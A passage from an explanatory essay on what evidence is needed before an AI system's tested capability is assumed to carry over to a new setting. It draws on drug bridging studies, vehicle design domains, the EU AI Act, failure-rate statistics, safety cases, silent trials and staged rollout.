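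Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a device works in a new hospital. A manufacturer recalls a product after somebody notices a fault, and nobody may ever notice that a pneumonia detector misses more cases at one hospital. Ren and colleagues did find that the problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned use, including use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, though only 12 of the 43 recalled devices had such reports. Showing that a device is equivalent to an earlier one doesn't prevent these problems, because the comparison covers the intended use and not how people actually use the device.

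### Drugs in a new population

Drug regulators have a more systematic way to decide whether results from one population apply to another. Since 1998 they have used ICH E5, a guideline written by an international body of regulators and drug companies. Suppose a company has tested a drug thoroughly in Europe and wants to sell it in Japan. Repeating every trial would take years and might add little. Under E5, the Japanese regulator can accept the European results if a *bridging study*, a smaller study in the new population, shows that they apply there.

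Regulators first consider how the populations differ and whether the drug is likely to be sensitive to those differences. Patients may have different genes or body weights, and doctors may diagnose the disease differently or prescribe other drugs alongside the new one. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the harmful dose is close to the effective one, or if the body breaks it down through an enzyme that varies between people. A drug with none of these properties may need no bridging study. For other drugs, it may be enough to measure how a marker such as blood pressure responds to several doses. When medical practice differs a lot or the type of drug is new to the region, the regulator may require a controlled trial.

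Sometimes a result carries over only after a correction, such as a lower dose. The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin works in both Asian and white patients, but Asian patients have about twice as much of it in their blood on the same dose. The American label therefore recommends starting Asian patients on 5 mg instead of the usual 10 to 20 mg.

E5 depends on knowing roughly why a drug's effect might change, and so does Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for carrying over experimental results. Pharmacologists can often identify the enzyme that breaks down a drug. Developers rarely know as much about a neural network, so nobody could have told in advance which of D'Amour and colleagues' eye-screening models would do badly with a new camera.

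### Automated vehicles

Rules for automated vehicles limit approval to the conditions in which the manufacturer says the system will work. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves while the person at the wheel does something else. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

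A car approved for one speed needs new evidence before it can be approved for a higher one. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's automated driving system for speeds up to 60 km/h in 2021 and up to 95 km/h in late 2024. The car must also detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, ask the driver to take over, and bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. Ariane's guidance unit had no such protection and shut down when a value exceeded its limit.

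The UN forum that produced Regulation 157 has since developed a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The newer regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for its stated use.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat the operational design domain as part of any safety claim, so extending the claim beyond that domain requires more evidence. They also warn against using records for purposes the records were not designed for. For example, American companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal regulator, but the reports do not show how far each fleet drove, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

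Evidence for a stated domain may not cover everything inside it. California had already allowed Waymo to drive on freeways when its cars entered closed construction zones there. Regulators can list roads, speeds and weather fairly easily but cannot list every situation that road crews and police may create.

### The EU AI Act

All these rules depend on a definite use. A 510(k) application states the intended use, and a proven-in-use claim compares the old conditions with the new ones. A general-purpose language model has no single intended use, so a regulator has no comparable use or set of conditions to check.

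The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between companies that make general-purpose models and those that provide systems for high-risk uses. Model makers must document their models and tell other developers what the models can and cannot do. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model makers' duties began to apply in August 2025.

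High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) summarizes the requirements for these uses, including risk management, testing, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The tests must suit the system's intended purpose, and the data must reflect the setting where people will use the system. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on these duties itself.

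Under this division, the company that knows the new use must show that the evidence applies to it. But that company usually knows much less about the model than the model's maker does, and it may not learn that the model has changed until its own tool starts to behave differently.

Mukundan and colleagues explain what the evidence for hiring would have to cover. A program may accurately predict how long past employees stayed, but that does not show that an applicant with a low score lacks diligence, because people also leave over poor working conditions or better offers. An employer also has records mostly for people it hired, so the program's accuracy on them is weak evidence about the kinds of applicants the employer used to reject.

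Companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Companies may benefit from clearer instructions, but until those dates the Act regulates the general models without requiring this evidence for the uses where errors do the most harm.

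### Do general-purpose models escape the old thresholds?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, thinks AI developers have abandoned standards that other dangerous technologies have to meet. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces those standards to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared with the everyday risks people normally accept. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate.

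Engineers can then turn a tolerable risk into a requirement for a particular system. At SIL 1, a safety function that acts only when needed may fail on no more than one occasion in ten, and at SIL 4 on no more than one in 10,000. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies instead offer general benchmarks and broad promises, such as saying that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or stating a use. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type and have no test for vehicles in general. In their view, a model's score on puzzles cannot show that it is fit to select military targets. Armed forces traditionally assess such fitness through field trials and operational tests, which the Pentagon's test office oversees, though that office has been reduced.

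Supporters of model-level rules reply that fixed-use rules suit these models poorly. Nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot, and requiring separate approval for each use would delay thousands of harmless ones. Some dangers also do not depend on the intended use. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model and spread quickly once it is available. Criminals will not seek approval before using a model to plan a cyberattack, so somebody has to test for that ability before release.

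Khlaaf and West answer that misuse is an old problem and that tests of a model's abilities do not identify the hazards of a particular system. They are right about the second point, but the tests are still useful. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks is good evidence about what a criminal could do with it, but poor evidence that it will interpret an intercepted phone call correctly. The danger is that an official accepts the cyberattack test in place of a test of how accurately the model interprets calls.

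The argument against using average human performance as a safety threshold is less convincing. AI fails in different ways from people, so it can introduce new hazards even if its error rate is the same. But where a person would otherwise do the job, a regulator who ignored how well people perform might keep the more dangerous option. In Sweden's breast-screening trial, researchers could judge the number of missed cancers only by comparing it with ordinary screening.

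Nuclear regulators have dealt with a smaller version of this problem with general computer platforms, from which engineers build many different reactor control systems. Under ONR's common position, the supplier states the conditions of use and assessors test the platform with a representative system, because nobody can test every possible configuration. Each power plant then compares its application with those conditions and tests whatever the earlier work did not cover. Some properties, such as the load on the communication network, can be fully checked only for the particular plant.

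This approach lets engineers reuse evidence without treating it as complete. It works because the supplier can predict roughly what a reactor control system will have to do. The AI Act also requires model makers to describe the tasks their models are meant for, but a description such as "writing, analysis and programming" is so broad that an employer or hospital could not use it to tell whether the maker's tests covered its own work.

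## What evidence should be required before a capability is assumed to carry over?

If an employer or hospital cannot tell whether a model maker's tests covered its own work, it has to run some tests itself. Statisticians can work out fairly precisely how many cases it should test. Choosing the cases and deciding how much weight to give the maker's results take more judgement, but medicine and engineering have procedures that users of AI can borrow.

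### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system fails on each case independently with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without failing, so doing so is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give such a run only a 5% chance:

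(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. One hundred failure-free trials are therefore compatible with a 3% failure rate. A buyer who wants the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 failure-free trials.

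Engineers use the same reasoning to work out how many failure-free hours proven-in-use software needs. Drug companies use the rule when no patient in their trials had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want an upper limit on the risk in such cases, because a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial.

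A system can also pass with some failures if the test is longer. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases with no failures, 470 with one or 630 with two.

As with proven-in-use software, the cases must be a fair sample of the target domain, and somebody must notice every failure. Independent results can also be hard to get. Running ten cases ten times each produces 100 results, but they mostly give information about those ten cases.

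*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 2025 crash comparison covered about a fifth of it.

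Even very safe cars will eventually be involved in a death, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would have to drive to measure that rate to within 20%. The fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates. A developer can have that evidence much sooner than evidence about deaths, but it carries over to deaths only if about the same share of crashes is fatal for the cars as for human drivers. A car that almost never hits anything in town but occasionally fails to detect a stopped lorry on a motorway would have a misleadingly good injury record.

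### Discounting evidence from another domain

Few buyers can collect thousands of their own cases, so they want to count the developer's results too. Medical statisticians can give such evidence partial credit with a *power prior*, which assigns results from an earlier study a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.1, data from 1,000 patients in the earlier study count as much as data from 100 patients in the new one.

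For results that are simply successes or failures, the calculation is short. Suppose that before seeing any evidence we consider every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After 1,000 clean runs in the source domain with weight *a*, and *m* clean runs in the target domain, the probability that the failure rate is above *u* is

(1 − *u*)^(1 + 1000*a* + *m*).

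Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on the failure rate in the target domain.

| Weight of the 1,000 source runs | Upper bound with no target runs | Upper bound with 200 clean target runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full weight) | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 1.4% |
| 0 (ignored) | 95% | 1.5% |

Without test runs in the target domain, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much weight one gives the developer's results. After 200 runs there without a failure, even someone who ignores those results can put the failure rate below 1.5%, and the choice of weight matters much less. A small test in the target domain can therefore settle much of the disagreement between an optimist and a sceptic.

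The choice of weight also needs evidence. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the main criticism of the method as the difficulty of choosing this weight. Statisticians can treat the weight as uncertain by giving it a probability distribution, but then they have to justify the distribution. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), which summarizes draft guidance, recommends that companies choose and justify their assumptions before a trial starts, taking into account the quality and relevance of the earlier data and the design of the studies behind it. For AI, the best support for a high weight would be a record of earlier systems whose results held up when those systems moved between the same two domains.

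Discounting also cannot correct a result that is wrong for the target domain. If a camera system had 1,000 clean runs in daylight but fails on 20% of cases at night, giving the daylight runs one-tenth weight still produces an upper bound of 2.9% on the failure rate. The right weight for night-time use would be zero. Discounting suits a general doubt about whether two domains are alike. When a tester knows how they differ, reweighting the results for each kind of case or testing the missing kind is better.

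### Joining separate studies

Testing more cases does not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Reynolds separates four things that people often confuse: a model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed that output, and the consequences of using the work. A sound study of one can still give no support to a claim about the next.

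He proposes an audit that records five facts about each study: what it tested, on which population of cases, under what conditions, with what outcome, and in what period. Two studies can form a chain only if the first ends where the second begins. One of his invented examples combines two studies. In the first, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant text. In the second, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. These results do not establish that the product's memos will be reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the product overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos they approve will be defective.

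Omissions are a problem in legal research tools. Reynolds points out that Magesh and colleagues tested commercial products and found hallucinations, and also found that Thomson Reuters gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of their questions.

Two studies can also match on all five facts and still lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose a strong system produces 10 defective drafts, eight that omit a case and two that invent one, while a weak system produces 40, two that omit a case and 38 that invent one. If reviewers catch every invention and no omissions, they catch 40 of the 50 defects, or 80%. Applying that rate to the strong system predicts that two of its defects will remain after review, but eight do, compared with two for the weak system. These numbers are made up, but Reynolds describes the same mechanism: a better model may make mistakes that are harder for a reviewer to see.

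In his longest example, which is entirely hypothetical, an Ontario employment-law group wants AI to draft research memos. The group would use the product for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee is likely to be owed. It freezes the software and selects 200 past requests of each kind, each from a different client's file. Before anyone sees the product's answers, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The product writes one draft normally and another after testers add similar but irrelevant cases to its search results. Scorers who do not know which version they are reading then check the memos before and after a lawyer's review.

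The firm decides in advance that it will tolerate defects in fewer than 3% of final memos, and no citations that lead nowhere.

| Request and search results (all figures hypothetical) | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final defect rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
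| Notice period, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

Review works very well for termination clauses and much less well for notice periods. If the firm had tested only termination clauses and assumed its lawyers would catch the same share of defects elsewhere, it would have expected one or two defective memos on notice periods instead of 18. Averaging the results for the two kinds of request would have hidden the difference.

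The second row would have passed if the firm had tested about ten more requests without finding another defect. But a firm that keeps adding cases until it gets the answer it wants will eventually approve a product that is not good enough, so it has to plan for extra cases before it starts.

The local test makes the benchmark unnecessary for this decision, but it does not show that the benchmark predicted anything, because the firm tried only one product. The firm could still use benchmark scores to choose which products to test.

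Averages can also hide changes within a single benchmark. Reynolds cites a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to test questions. Across 32 comparisons, the models' overall scores typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. A buyer who sees only the overall score cannot tell whether scores fell on the kind of question it needs the model to answer.

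Reynolds acknowledges that an organization can narrow a failing claim until it passes, and that researchers have not tested whether his audit leads to better decisions. The audit also takes a lot of work. A firm that cannot prepare 400 requests could instead check a few closed files and run the product alongside its lawyers for a while, but it should then approve a narrower use.

### What a safety case adds

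An audit can reveal a missing link between two studies, but someone still has to argue that the whole system is safe enough. Engineers make this argument in a safety case, a method that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. A safety case sets out the ways a system could cause harm, what the designers did about each, and why the evidence is good enough for a particular use in a particular place.

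The tuberculosis clinic described at the beginning could make the central claim that its program will not cause it to miss more cases than it does now. To support this, the clinic would have to argue that the program can read pictures from its old portable machine, that nurses respond correctly to the program's alarms, and that patients with unreadable pictures see a specialist. The archive results support only part of the first argument. Writing out the other two makes it obvious that nobody has tested them.

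*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026) lists several types of argument for AI safety cases, including that designers have restricted what the system can do and that the system is no worse than a baseline. For the clinic, the baseline would be its current way of reading X-rays.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think researchers on advanced AI use the term without following enough of the method. Much of that research describes arguments that developers make when a model is nearly ready for release, based on tests that found no unacceptable behaviour. In aviation, engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument.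 Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI to start early in development and continue until the system is retired.

Their criticism is sound, but the comparison with aviation is limited because an aircraft engineer can explain why a wing is strong enough, while nobody can yet explain most of what a large neural network does in similar detail. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests, which makes it even more important that those tests match the target domain.

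A safety case can also become a formality that people write to justify a decision they have already made, which engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may indeed stop looking for reasons why it isn't. Having a different team look for flaws in the argument would reduce this danger.

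### Testing people and AI together

The clinic's argument about how nurses respond to alarms should be tested with nurses. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes with help from a program that predicted emergencies. Compared with working without help, participants did 53% to 67% better when the program's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

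The program had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so testing the two separately would have suggested that each could make up for the other's mistakes. But nurses who saw a misleading prediction got those easy cases wrong as well. Adding notes beside the prediction to highlight relevant data in the patient's record did not significantly change this.

Nearly all the participants were students, and the researchers are developing software for the kind of joint testing they recommend. The experiment also cannot show how often a hospital's program would be that misleading. It is still a good reason for any test with users to include cases where the AI is wrong, because an ordinary sample from an accurate system may contain too few of them to show how people react.

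### An order of evidence

Practices from several fields can be combined into a sequence of steps for deciding whether a capability has carried over.

| Step | What the organization does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target use | States the task, users, setting and tolerable rate of errors | Intended uses of medical devices; operational design domains of vehicles |
| List the differences | Compares the target domain with the source and identifies what could change the result | Decisions about testing drugs in a new population |
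| Test on representative target cases | Selects cases by a written rule and counts the failures | Checks of medical AI at a new hospital |
| Run without acting on the outputs | Lets the system process live cases while people work as usual | Silent trials in hospitals |
| Compare with current practice | Runs a supervised or randomized trial with real users | Sweden's breast-screening trial |
| Expand in stages | Adds users or places gradually and stops if errors pass a set limit | Waymo's launches; safety checks during medical trials |

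The cheaper steps come first, so an unsuitable system can fail before it affects anyone. The closest existing example is in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs: development on past cases, tests at other places and times, a silent trial in which the system runs without influencing care, a small study of how doctors use it, a randomized trial, and continued monitoring. These stages are meant for a model with one purpose, and there is much less precedent for applying a similar sequence to a general-purpose model.

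Running a system silently can reveal problems that old data do not. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. It had scored 0.90 for ranking patients by risk, but it scored 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent test on new patients. Doctors could not see its predictions during this test, so no child's treatment depended on them. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent tests.

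*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports on AI used in Britain's National Health Service to look for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. Researchers hid its output from radiologists at first and used the results to prepare a safety case.

Hospitals still have no agreed way to run silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found wide variation between these trials and no formal guidance. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent trial can check a program's diagnoses and technical reliability but cannot directly show that it saves pathologists time. If an AI agent would have sent a different email from the one a person sent, a silent trial also cannot show how the customer would have replied.

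A trial with real users fills these gaps, but AI makes trials harder to run. Developers may update the model partway through, and people in the comparison group may use a chatbot without telling anyone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same model version throughout, checking whether participants follow the rules, and treating one trial as evidence about the model, task and group of users it tested. It also sets a stricter significance threshold for new findings, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would prevent some false findings of harm or benefit, but it requires larger trials, which may finish after the model is out of date.

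The last step needs a stopping rule, chosen before the organization has money and reputation at stake. Suppose a clinic will tolerate serious errors in 1% of cases and decides to stop if it sees seven such errors in its first 300 cases. If the true rate is 1%, it will stop unnecessarily about 3% of the time. If the rate is 4%, it will stop about 95% of the time, but at 2% it will stop only about 40% of the time. The clinic will therefore probably detect a large failure of transfer, but it may need many more cases to detect a smaller one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor and retire the AI they already use, so a hospital with a written stopping rule may not be counting errors.

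### The cost of waiting

Each of these steps takes time, and people may suffer in the meantime for lack of a useful system. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates this harm for self-driving cars by modelling 500 possible futures. In one comparison, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, keep improving, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the cars save 580,000. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them.

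The result depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock implies that a fleet with a death rate 10% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles before anyone could expect to show that the rate was lower at all, which would take a hundred test cars about a thousand years.

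This arithmetic also supports early release in one respect. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or 22 billion miles about every three days, so if self-driving cars were widespread, people would soon know whether they were safer. But if the cars were less safe than human drivers, developers would learn this from additional deaths. The RAND comparison leaves out that possibility because it assumes the 10% advantage from the start.

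Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all. Something similar later happened to one company, Cruise, after its crash in San Francisco. Kalra's husband was a founder of a company developing automated vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

AI companies make a related argument for releasing models in steps. No test team can think of everything that millions of people will try, so some failures appear only in use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly to find such failures. Kalra and Paddock likewise concluded that some uncertainty about automated cars would remain no matter what tests developers ran, and called for regulations that can change as evidence comes in.

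The argument is strong when early failures are mild, users notice them and the company can correct them quickly. It is much weaker for a system whose mistakes stay hidden or cause permanent harm. Reynolds objects that learning whether a high-stakes system is safe by letting it cause harm only makes other people bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Those people may not have agreed to take part. A pedestrian crossing in front of a test car, unlike a ChatGPT user who asks for a poem, has not chosen to try the product.

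Staged expansion keeps much of the benefit of early release, because the organization starts learning from real use while few people are exposed. Silent running can begin during other preparations, so it need not add much delay. In an emergency, an organization may have good reason to shorten the sequence, as Ukraine did with its drones. It should then record which steps it skipped, so that someone can complete them once there is time.

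### Matching the evidence to the stakes

A company can use AI to summarize its own meetings without a randomized trial, because the people who attended can spot mistakes and a missed one does little harm. It would need much better evidence before letting the same model reject job applicants, who cannot see the errors and may never learn why they were rejected.

People also need more evidence in advance when a mistake is hard to undo. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so a trial period may be the quickest way to test a coding assistant, whereas a patient cannot reverse a wrong course of chemotherapy. Organizations can sometimes make errors easier to reverse, for example by having the system prepare payments a day before they go out, so that staff have time to correct them. That may be cheaper than proving that the system almost never makes a mistake.

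The evidence required should also depend on how many people an error could affect before anyone notices. A clerk who misunderstands a rule mishandles only their own cases, but a model can repeat the mistake across every office that uses it. If an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a day with a 1% error rate and audits them once a month, about 3,000 people will have received a wrong decision before the first audit.

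Weaker evidence may be acceptable when the alternative is poor. A rural clinic with no radiologist has more reason to try an X-ray program than a Swedish hospital where two specialists read every mammogram. Even a mediocre program might help the clinic's patients, and each month of waiting does them more harm. But the clinic still has to check for harms the program could introduce. Patients with a cough may currently travel to a hospital because nobody at the clinic can reassure them. If the program wrongly tells them they are healthy, they may stay at home, and the clinic could detect fewer cases than before.

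### Who should judge?

No single organization has all the evidence, since the developer knows the model while a law firm or hospital knows its own cases, staff and results. Reynolds therefore argues that the developer should share detailed results and announce changes, and that the organization using the model should test the complete process on its own cases. If nobody can test a claim, he considers that a defect in the argument for relying on it.

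Both also have reasons to want a favourable answer. Lin and colleagues note that operators of automated vehicles hold the most complete records of mileage and failures but have an interest in the conclusion. Waymo's crash comparison relied on the company's own mileage records. Lin and colleagues do not think this invalidates such studies, but they want companies to publish their definitions and assumptions, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible.

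For low-stakes uses, an organization that would itself be harmed by errors can reasonably judge whether the evidence is sufficient. When errors would harm other people, that decision should go to someone who has no stake in the sale or launch and can see the failed runs as well as the successful ones. The outside judges of MYCIN's prescriptions had that independence, and so did ALPAC when the government asked it to assess machine translation.

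Statisticians and engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but they cannot determine from their expertise alone how many failures are acceptable. In Reynolds's example, the hypothetical law firm chose the 3% limit itself, and its clients might have chosen a lower one. The people who would be affected by the errors should have a say in the limit before testing begins, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the system has already met.
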